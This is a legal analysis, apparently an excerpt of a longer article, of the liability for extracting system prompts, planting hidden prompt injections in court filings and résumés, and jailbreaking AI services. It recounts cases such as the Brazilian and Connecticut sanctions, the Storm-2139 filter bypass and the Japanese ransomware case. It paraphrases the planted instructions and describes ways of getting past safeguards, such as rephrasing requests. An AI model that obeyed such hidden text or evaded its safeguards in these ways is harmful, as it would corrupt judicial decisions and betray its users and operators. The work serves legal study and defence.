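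The comparison helps an operator whose product needs a system prompt but has no sure way to hide it. But duPont had not invited the photographers to look, whereas a chatbot's operator invites questions from everyone with an account. Goldman adds that standards change with technology. Aerial photography was expensive in 1970, while anyone can now look at a site on Google Earth. If extracting prompts has become a hobby, a court may be less willing to call it devious.

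*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) deals more directly with information on a public website. Compulife let anyone look up life insurance quotes online, and the defendants used a bot to collect a huge number. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, held that this could be improper even though each quote was public, because a person typing in queries could never have collected so much. The court also held that a method doesn't become proper just because the owner's defences were weak.

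Under *Compulife*, information on a public site can therefore still be a trade secret. But the case is less useful against prompt extraction than Bush and Gray suggest, because the court objected to how much the bot took. A system prompt may be only a page long, and a chatbot may reveal all of it in answer to one question that any visitor could have asked. The case applies better to a competitor that sends thousands of automated queries to copy a chatbot's medical knowledge. Neither appeals court's decision would have bound the judges in Massachusetts.

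Most lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Law were doubtful about a claim based on prompts alone. Fabio Marino said a user with legitimate access could argue that asking the right questions isn't misappropriation, but thought juries tend to sympathize with companies that made reasonable efforts to protect their secrets. Agatha Liu called prompt extraction "not a good thing, but it's not terribly illegal".

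### Failed attempts and published prompts

A user who tries to extract a system prompt and fails has acquired nothing. Pathway argued that this should end the case, since misappropriation requires acquiring, disclosing or using a secret. But the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a court forbid threatened misappropriation, so a competitor that keeps trying could face an injunction, though it is much harder to see what damages it would owe.

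A contract can cover attempts more easily. OpenEvidence's terms forbade any "attempt to circumvent" its protective measures, so a user could breach them without learning anything. The company would still face the usual difficulties in proving that the user had agreed to the terms and that the breach had caused a loss.

A user who extracts the prompt and posts it online takes a different risk from a competitor who keeps it. Publication can destroy the secret, and disclosure is a separate form of misappropriation. An enthusiast with no commercial motive could therefore harm an operator more than a competitor could. But the operator would first have to show that the enthusiast used improper means, and most enthusiasts only asked the chatbot for the prompt.

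State-law claims are not a reliable substitute. Pathway cited a Massachusetts ruling that merely using a company's information is not unfair competition if no intellectual property right protects it. Copyright law can also preempt a claim for unjust enrichment. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed such a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis because it was essentially about unauthorized use of copyrighted articles. A claim over a copied system prompt could fail the same way, although Stearns let OpenEvidence's claim against Doximity continue.

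### Is a refusal a measure that controls access?

Under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a company suing over a single act of circumvention must show that copyright protects the work, that a technological measure "effectively controls access" to it, and that the defendant circumvented the measure.

The first requirement rules out many jailbreaks. A model's answer to a homework question probably has no copyright. OpenEvidence still listed its chatbot's answers among its protected works, along with its source code. A system prompt is more likely to be copyrighted because people usually write it, though a few bare instructions might not be creative enough.

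Under the statute's definition of the second requirement, a measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, people need to apply "information, or a process or a treatment" with the copyright owner's authority to reach the work. A password fits this definition because the owner gives it to some people, who enter it to get in. A model's refusal to reveal its instructions works differently because there is nothing an authorized person could enter to get a different answer. The homework tutor refuses the pupil and would also refuse the operator's own engineer in the chat.

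A case about web crawlers shows how strictly a court can read the definition. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and other sites, used robots.txt files to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages, and alleged that OpenAI's crawler ignored them. On 15 December 2025 Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed the Section 1201 claim. He wrote that a robots.txt file controls access no better than a "keep off the grass" sign, because a crawler that ignores it can read the page without doing anything further. He also found that OpenAI had not circumvented anything, because circumvention requires an act that disables or voids the measure, such as decrypting a file.

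A refusal does more than a sign, because it withholds the text from most people who ask. Stein distinguished a 2007 case in which a robots.txt file had actually prevented people from viewing archived pages, and the court had treated the file as a technological measure. An operator could argue that its refusals are technological measures too, because they also block access.

The operator would still have trouble with Stein's second reason. A user who rephrases a question does not disable the refusal training, which will work the same way for the next user. The operator could answer that the statute also forbids "avoiding" or "bypassing" a measure, and that a successful prompt does this. But in a 2024 review of exemptions for researchers, as Pathway summarizes it, the US Copyright Office concluded that adversarial prompts are technologically indistinguishable from ordinary ones and so do not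 count as circumvention. Courts can disagree with the Office, but so far no court has ruled the other way on prompts.

### Reddit v. SerpApi

A 2026 ruling in another New York case gives companies more hope. Google uses a system called SearchGuard to keep automated visitors out of its search results. It sets tests, including CAPTCHAs, that a browser with a human user normally passes. Reddit's posts appear in those results under a licence. Reddit alleged that the data company SerpApi sold a tool that got past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors, and that the AI search company Perplexity used it to collect Reddit's content.

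Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* explains that the defendants made an argument much like Pathway's, that a measure can't control access to something the public can already read. The court rejected it because SearchGuard can control bots' access even though it lets people in, much as a door with facial recognition might open for residents but not for strangers. The court let Reddit's main circumvention claims go forward, but Reddit still has to prove its allegations.

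The two New York rulings can be reconciled because a crawler can read a page by ignoring robots.txt, but it has to defeat SearchGuard's tests to see Google's results. A model's refusal falls between these two measures. It blocks some requests, as SearchGuard does, but it does not distinguish visitors who may see the system prompt from those who may not, because no visitor may see it. The *Reddit* reasoning is therefore more useful to a company that checks who its users are than to one that relies on its model to refuse.

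That should have helped OpenEvidence, which checked medical ID numbers at registration. But in *Power v. Connectweb* (2024), a judge in its home court, the federal court in Massachusetts, had already held that someone who enters a valid username and password without permission does not circumvent the password system, because the system works as intended. The same reasoning could cover someone who uses a real doctor's number without permission. If so, the false credentials would be OpenEvidence's best evidence of unauthorized access and improper means, but they would not help its claim under Section 1201.

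A company that loses a hacking claim over a technical safeguard might still have a claim under Section 1201. Kerr, for example, regards CAPTCHAs as a mere speed bump under the CFAA, but in *Reddit* they were part of a measure that plausibly controlled access under copyright law.

Ownership of the work can also decide a case. In California, a federal court dismissed Google's Section 1201 claims against SerpApi because Google had not explained what its licences allowed, while Reddit succeeded by describing specific terms that required protection of its content. An operator that wrote its own system prompt would not have this problem. It might still have to connect the extraction to copyright infringement, which could include copying the prompt into a rival product but not merely reading it. One federal appeals court required this connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), other courts disagree,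 and the *Reddit* court found it unnecessary to choose.

Companies have a financial reason to keep bringing claims under Section 1201 despite these difficulties. A company that wins can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving a loss. If a court counted 30 successful prompts as 30 acts, the award would be between $6,000 and $75,000.

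## What happens to people who plant instructions for someone else's AI?

OpenEvidence accused its competitors of typing prompts into OpenEvidence's chatbot. But someone who hides instructions in a court filing, web page or email may never use the victim's AI product. In that case, there is no account to close and usually no contract to enforce. The clearest penalties so far have come from judges who caught people hiding instructions in cases before them.

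### The petition in Parauapebas

On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, ruled on a worker's claim for about R$842,500 in overtime, severance and other pay. The petition that opened the case contained a line in white text on a white background. The line instructed any AI reading the petition to contest it only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, regardless of any other commands it received.

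The court used Galileu, a generative AI tool that Brazil's labour courts share. According to the Conselho Nacional de Justiça (2026), the council that oversees the country's courts, Galileu flagged and blocked the suspicious text, which the judge also checked. The judge found that the two lawyers who signed the petition meant to influence any AI that the court or the other side might use. The wording better fits an AI used by the other side, since contesting a petition is the defendant's job. But the defendant never filed a defence, and the worker won part of the claim by default.

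*Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin's analysis for the bar association of Mato Grosso, sets out the judge's reasoning. Article 5 of Brazil's civil procedure code requires everyone in a case to act in good faith. Article 77 allows a fine of up to 20 percent of the value of the claim for an act against "the dignity of justice". The judge set the fine at 10 percent, about R$84,000 or US$16,000, and made the two lawyers jointly liable for it. The judge also referred them to the bar and to the regional labour court's disciplinary office.

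Article 77 normally exempts lawyers from these fines and leaves their discipline to the bar. The judge held that the exemption protects lawyers' independence when they represent a client, and that sabotaging the court's work is not representation. The client did not help draft the petition, so fining the client would have punished the wrong person. Sagin considers this reasoning sound. However, the text of the exemption contains no exception for sabotage, which is probably the strongest ground for an appeal.

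### Later cases in Brazil

The Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, the labour appeals court for the state of Bahia, soon dealt with a similar case. On 6 May, six days before the Parauapebas ruling, a lawyer had signed an appeal that contained an instruction, in white text under the signature block, to grant every request. Galileu flagged part of the instruction, and the judge's staff found the rest by pasting the document into a word processor.

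The court fined the lawyer 10 percent of the value of the claim for litigating in bad faith, plus R$30,000 for the offence against the dignity of justice. Judge Léa Nunes wanted the client to share the penalty, but two colleagues outvoted her because the client had played no part. The court then decided the appeal on the evidence and awarded the worker overtime that the lower court had refused.

It also referred the lawyer to the bar, the federal police and federal prosecutors, naming procedural fraud and computer intrusion as possible crimes. The referral did not itself charge the lawyer with a crime, and whether the fraud offence applies is disputed. Sagin explains that the offence covers artificially altering the state of a place, thing or person during a case to mislead a judge or an expert. Hidden text is aimed at software, and it misleads a judge only if the judge relies on what the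 software writes.

In June 2026 the bar association in Rondônia, Brazil, suspended a lawyer it was investigating for prompt injection. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) stresses that the suspension was provisional and did not decide guilt. The Superior Court of Justice, one of the country's highest courts, found hidden commands in petitions in its own files and began cataloguing them for possible sanctions. On 9 June the Conselho Nacional de Justiça approved guidance telling courts to treat case files as untrusted data, separate suspicious content from visible text and keep auditable records. The known cases include only those that someone caught, so they don't show how often hidden text goes unnoticed.

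### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who has no lawyer, is suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. In late July 2026, Elliott filed a motion for default, which asks the court to rule against an opponent for failing to respond properly. The motion contained instructions in tiny white text for any AI model to agree with the motion and reverse a clerk's earlier refusal.

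Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings. The hidden text was found because the document had more white space than Elliott's other filings. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits someone working for the court with noticing this, while Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, credit Judge Walter Spader, who was reading a paper copy. On 31 July Spader ordered Elliott to come and explain, and warned against concealing text. Elliott then hid jokes and a link to a SpongeBob video in further filings, including one made on the morning of the hearing.

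Elliott said the instructions were an "audit" to find out whether the court was using AI, because some motions had come back with only the word "denied". Spader did not find this credible. An audit would have needed only a harmless instruction, such as putting the word "marmalade" in the output, but Elliott had written instructions for a favorable ruling.

Spader's decision of 6 August relied partly on sections 4-2(b) and 4-9 of Connecticut's Practice Book, under which people certify that they are filing in good faith. The state's new court rule on AI requires people to verify what their own AI produces but doesn't mention tampering with what someone else's AI reads, so Spader also invoked the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a message to the judge that the other side can't see or answer.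 *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) also quotes Spader as saying that Elliott could have addressed the court's possible use of AI in visible words, and that hiding the words was itself evidence of a malicious purpose.

Elliott may no longer file electronically and must bring paper copies to the clerk's office. Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably work. Elliott objected, telling 404 Media that clerks scan paper filings, so pale grey text could still reach a computer. It could, but it would have to be visible on the page to survive the scan. The lawsuit continues, and Elliott may still use AI to prepare filings after checking what it produces.

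Alston & Bird, an American law firm, says this appears to be the first time a US court has sanctioned a litigant for trying to manipulate a court's AI. The decision does not bind other courts because it is unpublished and came from a trial judge. Spader cited the Parauapebas ruling only as an illustration. Bush and Gray wrote about both cases in September and mention no appeal in either.

### Why neither court needed a hacking law

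Both judges punished the attempt. The Parauapebas judge held that the wrong was complete once the lawyers had put the command into a document they filed. Spader compared Elliott's text to a concealed lie that the intended victim never reads. Liability therefore did not depend on whether the defendant responded in one case or whether any AI was involved in the other, although the Brazilian judge considered the lack of harm when setting the fine.

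A CFAA claim would have been hard to win on the Connecticut facts, because nobody obtained information from a computer or damaged one. Spader could avoid those questions because people who bring a case must be honest with the court, and the court can enforce that duty itself, even against someone who isn't a lawyer. American lawyers who tried the same thing would also face professional rules on candour and fairness and, in federal court, Rule 11, which governs what a person certifies by signing a filing.

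Patent applicants owe a comparable duty to the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners use AI tools to search applications. Bush and Gray point out that the office can strike a dishonestly filed paper or end the proceeding. A court can also make the resulting patent unenforceable, but only with clear and convincing evidence that the applicant meant to deceive the office and that the office would otherwise have refused the patent. That penalty, unlike the court sanctions, would usually depend on whether the trick worked.

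### When the planter owes the victim no such duty

Suppose a stranger sends a company's employee an email with hidden text that makes the employee's AI assistant send a customer list to an outside address, much as EchoLeak could have done. The stranger has deliberately obtained private information but has not appeared before a court or signed anything.

The CFAA offence of obtaining information is hard to apply here because it depends on unauthorized access. The stranger never logged in, and the assistant had permission to read both the email and the list. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a Cornell Policy Review article, that *Van Buren* leaves a gap because the attack succeeds without anyone bypassing an access barrier. The assistant also cannot supply the intent that the statute requires.

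*Amazon v. Perplexity* makes the gap look wider, since the Ninth Circuit held that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers merely by sending instructions to a customer's assistant. But those customers wanted the assistant to shop for them, while the employee never wanted to send anyone the list. Because the court held that an assistant is a tool, a prosecutor can argue that the stranger was the person using it.

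Prosecutors can also use section 2(b) of Title 18, a general federal rule that punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they had done it directly. Opening the company's customer list without permission would be such an act. This rule, which Khanna does not discuss, is probably the best way to fill the gap in a criminal case. It would be less useful to a company suing for damages, because it is a rule of criminal law.

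British law covers this conduct more easily. Making a computer do something in order to secure unauthorized access to data is enough for the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act, and that description fits the stranger's email fairly well.

### Damage and fraud

The CFAA's damage offence doesn't require the offender to access anything. Deleting a company's backups is plainly damage, though copying a customer list probably isn't. Khanna cites security researchers who found hidden instructions for agents to delete backup directories.

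The offence also requires the planter to transmit a program, information, code or command, and Khanna doubts that ordinary language is any of these. The doubt is weakest for a sentence telling an agent to delete files, since that is a command in the everyday sense and the agent carries it out. Khanna also asks whether the planter causes a transmission to the victim's computer if the agent's own decisions come in between. This is easier to show for an email, which the planter sends to the victim's system, than for a web page, which reaches that system only when an agent fetches it.

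A fraud charge may fit better when the planter wants money. The CFAA's own fraud offence also requires unauthorized access, but the federal wire fraud statute does not. It covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception through interstate communications. Khanna mentions a hidden instruction that came with a PayPal link and full directions for a $5,000 payment. The planter would argue that fraud means deceiving a person, and that the text misled only software. This defence is much weaker if the agent gives its user a false reason for the payment and the user then approves it.

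A prompt injection can be the first step in an ordinary crime. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes a flaw that the security firm PromptArmor found in December 2025 in Vincent, a legal research assistant. Hidden text in a document could make Vincent display a fake login page that sent the attacker whatever the user typed. Logging in with a password stolen this way would be a familiar kind of unauthorized access. Vincent's owner fixed the flaw after PromptArmor reported it.

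### Proposals to close the gap

Khanna would amend the CFAA's definition of "exceeds authorized access" to include cases where someone compels an authorized system to act outside its user's objectives. That would cover the stolen customer list, but it is too broad unless the planter's intent also matters. For instance, no attacker planted the gerbil instruction that Willison's documentation tool picked up. A shop that posts a notice telling AI agents to leave is also trying to make them act against their users' objectives. An offence limited to planting instructions in order to take data or money, or to damage a system, would exclude both cases.

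Khanna's second proposal would require companies that deploy agents to take reasonable precautions against injection. A precedent is the 2003 case in which the clothing company Guess settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that it had failed to protect customers' data against SQL injection. The requirement would give victims someone to sue when they can't find the person who planted the instructions, but it would not make that person liable.

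### Hidden text that protects its author

Some people plant instructions to keep AI systems away. Researchers at the security firm Tracebit placed text beside passwords and keys in cloud storage, according to an example on Schneier's blog under *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. An AI hacking agent that read the text would often refuse to continue, because the text contained a request for something the agent's safeguards prohibit. Refusal training, which fails against an ordinary-looking injection, is useful here because the defender wants the model to refuse.

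A website owner might hide text telling AI scrapers not to copy an article. It is hard to see what law this would break, since the text only turns the scraper away and takes nothing from its operator. The owner would face much greater legal risk if the text told the scraper to delete its operator's files, because the CFAA's damage offence has no exception for retaliation.

A conference that bans reviewers from pasting papers into a chatbot could hide text in the papers to catch those who do. If the text is an instruction to include an odd but harmless phrase, a review containing that phrase is good evidence that the reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot. It doesn't prove that the reviewer took the judgement from the chatbot, since they may have used it only to polish the prose. The organizers would also have to make sure that the hidden instruction didn't affect the verdict on the paper.

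### Résumés and scientific papers

The study that Bush and Gray cite suggests that job applicants rarely hide commands in their résumés. Fewer than one in a thousand of its nearly 200,000 résumés contained one, though Alston & Bird writes that applicants "routinely" hide them. Most of the hidden text listed invented skills or jobs, which an employer can treat like any other lie on an application.

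Bush and Gray advise employers to compare what a person sees on the page with what software extracts from the file, and to have a person make the final decision. They warn against rejecting every file with invisible text, because scanned documents and accessibility features can also contain it. Automatic rejection could therefore penalize an applicant who uses accessible formatting. An employer that finds a hidden command can reject the applicant without showing that any law was broken.

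In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported hidden instructions in 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review, with lead authors from 14 institutions. The instructions typically asked AI systems for a positive review. This is the best-known evidence about scientific papers, but a count of cases doesn't show how common the practice is. One author agreed that the instructions were inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn, while another defended them as a check on lazy reviewers who use AI. That defence has the same flaw as Elliott's, because checking on reviewers doesn't require asking for praise. The International Conference on Machine Learning called such prompts misconduct and compared them to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it.

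## What if a jailbreak is sold or used to commit another crime?

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using access keys stolen from its customers to make images that its rules forbid. On 19 December it sued ten unidentified people in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia, accusing them of selling access to AI models and software to bypass the safeguards. AI companies have rarely gone to court over bypassed safeguards, and even in this case most of the claims rest on the stolen keys.

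### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and alleges that it abused Azure OpenAI, a service that lets businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a string of 52 random characters that works like a password, and the customer pays for whatever anyone generates with it. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft did not know how the group obtained all of them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a blog post about the filing, says members collected credentials that customers had left exposed in public sources.

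According to the complaint, the group built two pieces of software. One gave users a page for requesting images from DALL-E, and the other relayed the requests to Microsoft with a stolen key attached. The first was also designed to stop Microsoft's system from rewording requests, and it showed users when a filter had rejected one, which helps an attacker learn from each failure. The group's software could also remove the data inside an image that identified it as AI-generated. Microsoft alleged that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

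Microsoft divides the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted them and sold access at various prices, and users who made the images. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who it said appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

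Before the suit became public in January 2025, the court let Microsoft seize a website that the group used. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft could then redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators and begin gathering evidence. Members of the group started blaming one another online, and some apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members. Masada's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* says that Microsoft also cut off the group's access and strengthened its own safeguards.

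Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the case as No. 1:24-cv-02323, before Judge Michael Nachmanoff, and shows no judgment. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, the company's list of its cases up to June 2026, reports the seizure but no judgment or arrest, although it mentions arrests and prison sentences in other cases. The accusations against the four people therefore remain unproven. The seizure order also gives little support to Microsoft's legal theories, because Microsoft obtained it while the case was sealed and before it knew the defendants' names.

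### What would remain against a paying customer

The table shows what would remain of Microsoft's case if a customer had used only a key they had paid for and got past the image filter by rewording requests.

| Claim | What Microsoft relied on | Against the paying customer |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Entry with stolen keys | Fails unless a court treats the filter as a gate |
| Section 1201, circumvention | Stolen keys and getting around the filter | The part about the filter remains |
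| Section 1201, supplying tools | Software made to defeat access controls | Applies only to suppliers |
| Lanham Act (trademarks) | Microsoft's trademark in data attached to the images | Remains, but looks weak |
| RICO (racketeering) | A pattern of fraud with stolen keys | Fails |
| Trespass to chattels | Unauthorized use of Microsoft's computers | Weak, because the customer had permission to use them |
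| Interference with contracts | Draining other customers' accounts | Fails |

The hacking claim hardly depends on a jailbreak. Microsoft alleged that three of the users had entered its systems with the group's help, and it accused them of violating the CFAA even though it said they did not appear to have made anything that broke its terms.

Only the first Section 1201 claim treats getting past the filters as a wrong in itself. Microsoft alleged that doing so gave the defendants access to parts of its copyrighted software that were otherwise closed to them. It is unclear which parts Microsoft meant, since a user whose request passes the filter receives only an image. Microsoft could answer that the filter controls access to the image generator, because a rejected request never reaches it. This argument is stronger than the one a company could make about refusal training, because a filter is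 a separate program. But a paying customer already has a licence to use the image generator, and the filter only limits what the customer may ask it to make.

The trademark claim has a different problem. It alleges a false origin, but Microsoft's own system adds the trademark to each image's data to record which service made the image. That record would be true for a paying customer, so it is an awkward basis for the claim.

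The obvious claim against a paying customer is breach of contract. In its complaint, Microsoft quoted a clause in its customer agreement against working around "any technical limitations", but it did not claim breach, presumably because people who use someone else's key never accepted the agreement. In a later suit, Microsoft accused two people of opening more than 580 fraudulent accounts to obtain certificates that made malware look like legitimate software. According to internetcases, Microsoft did claim breach of contract in that case. It would still have to prove that our customer caused it a loss, which is hard when the customer has paid for every image.

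### What sellers risk

A supplier can be liable without using the tool. Microsoft left the defendant in Hong Kong out of its hacking claim, apparently because it linked this person to a version of the software aimed at Google's cloud service. It still sued them under the part of Section 1201 that forbids supplying tools designed mainly to circumvent access controls. Microsoft asked for statutory damages for at least 2,500 violations, which would total $500,000 to $6.25 million. But it would have to prove that the defendant's tools were meant to defeat Microsoft's controls and not just Google's.

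Many sellers offer something simpler than Storm-2139's software. Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024) describes services on criminal markets that send jailbreaks to OpenAI's models for their customers. The Japanese security company found that criminals were turning to this approach instead of building their own models. If the seller pays for the account, a Section 1201 claim depends on the unsettled question of whether a model's safeguards control access to a copyrighted work.

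If a buyer uses a jailbreak to commit an ordinary crime, prosecutors can charge the seller as an accomplice. American federal law punishes a person who helps with a crime, intending it to succeed, as if they had committed it. English law is similar. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that an accomplice must have assisted or encouraged the crime and meant to do so, and can be guilty even if the main offender is never convicted. The help can be slight. In *Giannetto* (1997), the Court of Appeal thought that a husband who replied "oh goody" when told of a plan to kill his wife would have given enough encouragement.

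The seller's intent is harder to prove. Sellers will find it difficult to claim ignorance if they advertise a service for writing ransomware and help a buyer repair the code. Someone who posts a prompt that makes a chatbot swear is probably safe from prosecution, even if a stranger later adapts it for fraud. Microsoft alleged that Storm-2139's sellers gave customers detailed instructions for making harmful images, and such instructions would be useful evidence of intent in a criminal case.

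A person who sells a jailbreak is also not an accomplice unless the buyer commits an offence. If a classmate sells the pupil a story that gets answers out of the homework tutor, it is doubtful that the pupil commits an offence by using it. The operator could perhaps sue the classmate for persuading the pupil to break a contract, but it would face the same difficulty over damages.

Under British law, a seller can commit an offence before any buyer acts. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing it is likely to be used to commit, or to help commit, one of the Act's main offences. A service sold for writing malware fits this description well, because the buyer will probably use the malware to damage someone's computer. A tool for making forbidden images doesn't fit unless getting past the filter is itself computer misuse. The EU directive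 on attacks against information systems has a comparable rule for programs designed mainly to commit the offences it covers.

OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026) reports that Chinese courts convicted people under obscenity law for selling AI tools and tutorials for making pornography. The entry is an AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor, and it doesn't specify whether the tutorials taught jailbreaking.

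### Crimes committed with the output

When prosecutors pursue a user, they usually charge the crime committed with the model's output. If someone uses a chatbot to write letters that trick people into sending money, the offence is fraud. It makes no difference whether the model refused at first, or whether the sender could have written the letters without it.

When the crime begins depends on the offence. Under the CFAA, a prosecutor has to show that someone used malware, or tried or conspired to use it, because writing it is not enough. Japan punishes writing malware if the author intends it to run on other people's computers without their consent. American federal law on sexual images of children covers computer-generated images that look like a real child, and obscene images even if no such child exists, so a user can commit a serious crime as soon as the model produces the picture.

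The law on sexual images of adults has changed since Microsoft discovered Storm-2139. In May 2025, the United States enacted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime, under certain conditions, to publish sexual images of an identifiable adult without consent, including images made with AI. The Act doesn't apply to the conduct Microsoft described in 2024, which predates it, and it punishes publishing the images but not making them. Britain went further in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which covers creating an intimate image of an adult without consent and asking for one.

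A jailbreak can help prove that a user knew what they were doing. For example, a user might ask a model for a letter that appears to come from a bank and collects people's passwords. The model refuses and explains that this would be fraud, but the user invents an innocent reason, gets the letter and sends it to 500 people. The refusal makes it hard for the user to claim they didn't understand what the letter was, and the false reason suggests they tried to hide its purpose. Records of the conversation may well exist, since Azure OpenAI normally keeps requests and answers for up to 30 days, and Microsoft alleged that Storm-2139's own software logged its users' prompts.

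But the conversation proves much less without the 500 letters. A company training staff to recognize fraud might ask for the same letter, be refused and rephrase the request. Getting past a refusal shows that the user wanted the answer and probably knew the service was meant to withhold it. A prosecutor still has to prove the intent the offence requires, such as an intent to defraud. Many criminals will never leave this evidence, because the model answers their first request.

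### The ransomware case in Japan

On 25 October 2024, the Tokyo District Court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki, of creating a computer virus with generative AI. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) relays a report that he was the first person in Japan convicted of a crime involving generative AI. Prosecutors had asked for four years in prison, and the court sentenced him to three years, suspended for four. None of the reports mentions an appeal.

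Police had arrested Hayashi in May that year. The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) translates the alleged offence as making records "containing unauthorised commands". According to the indictment, he wrote the code around 31 March 2023. It could encrypt files and display a demand for payment in cryptocurrency. The Penal Code sets a maximum of three years for this offence, so the request for four suggests that the case included other charges.

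It is less clear whether Hayashi jailbroke anything. Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that he got past the safeguards by repeatedly rephrasing his requests, and that he said the work took less than six hours. But Trend Micro notes that prosecutors described the tool as an "unofficial version" of ChatGPT. It also cites news reports that he knew about the safeguards on official services and chose services with weaker ones, where he asked for the parts he needed without saying what they were for. If so, he mostly avoided safeguards instead of defeating them.

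Hayashi was charged with making the virus, so the court did not have to decide which account was right. Prosecutors also did not need a jailbreak to show his intent, because he admitted that he wanted to make money from ransomware. In another Japanese case, police arrested three teenagers in early 2025 for allegedly breaking into a mobile phone company's system using their own program. They had used a chatbot to speed up the work, but Trend Micro's account does not mention them bypassing any safeguards.

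### Alien Chat and other Chinese cases

In the best-known Chinese case, the operators of a product, rather than its users, were accused of steering a model past its limits. The product, Alien Chat, launched in 2023 and offered conversations with AI companions. China Daily reports that its developers built it on a foreign model. In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced one developer to four years in prison and another to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit.

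OECD's *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026) explains that the court held the developers responsible because they had deliberately changed the model's prompts, in effect its system prompt, to make it produce obscene content. The court convicted them over what the app produced and the money they made from it, though an AI company could also call their conduct a breach of its terms. According to ComplexDiscovery, the app had brought in more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) from 24,000 paying users by the time the developers were arrested in April 2024.

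The court also relied on a sample of the app's conversations. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the sample covered 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, and that 3,618 of the chats, or 29 percent, contained obscene material. This is strong evidence that the app often produced such material, but it doesn't show how much resulted from the developers' instructions. Some users may have prompted their companions for it, and the underlying model might have produced it without special instructions.

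The developers appealed to the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that the court adjourned the hearing in January 2026 to obtain expert opinions on technical questions. If the original model is still available, an expert could run it on the same conversations with and without the developers' instructions and compare the results. A large difference would support the conviction, while a small one would help the defence argue that the instructions had little effect.

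A later case in Zhejiang province involved changes to the model itself. OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026) reports that a former game programmer and his team modified an image and video model to bypass its safety controls, then generated hundreds of thousands of obscene images for profit. As in the Shanghai case, the offence concerned the material and its sale, and the court sentenced six people for producing and distributing illegal content.

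### Should jailbreaking be an offence in itself?

Microsoft's suit and the Japanese and Chinese convictions all relied on laws that aren't about jailbreaking. In an academic paper, Krook proposes a more direct approach, with offences for people who knowingly and intentionally bypass an AI system's safeguards. The proposal is not before a legislature.

Krook's main concern is agents that hire people through online job platforms. Suppose a user gets past an agent's safeguards and tells it to recover a debt by any means. The agent hires a stranger to collect property from the debtor's house, and the stranger takes it, believing it belongs to the user. This would normally be burglary, but the stranger lacks criminal intent, the agent can't have any in law, and the user may never have intended a burglary. An offence of bypassing safeguards would at least cover the one thing the user did deliberately.

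It is hard to decide what intent the new offence should require. If intending to bypass the safeguard is enough, the pupil with the homework tutor becomes a criminal. If the user must also intend a further crime, the offence mostly repeats the existing law on attempts and accomplices, though it could catch people earlier in their preparation. The offence would also let companies influence what counts as a crime. Companies adjust their safeguards between versions of a model, so getting the same answer could require a criminal bypass in one version and only an ordinary question in the next.

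The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, had a narrower target. It included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to create sexual images of children. Prosecutors would have to prove the model's purpose, but not that anyone had defeated a safeguard. The offence could therefore cover someone who adapts a model for that purpose and never uses it, but not someone who persuades a general-purpose chatbot to answer a request it had refused.

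## Are security researchers protected?

Testing a model's safeguards means trying to get past them, which OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid without permission. Suppose a computer scientist opens an account with the homework tutor to test how often a pupil can trick it into giving the final answer, and whether it gives weaker hints to pupils with foreign-sounding names. The first test breaks a rule against bypassing safeguards, and the second may break a rule against giving false information, because the scientist has to invent the pupils.

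The scientist faces several risks, and no single protection covers them all.

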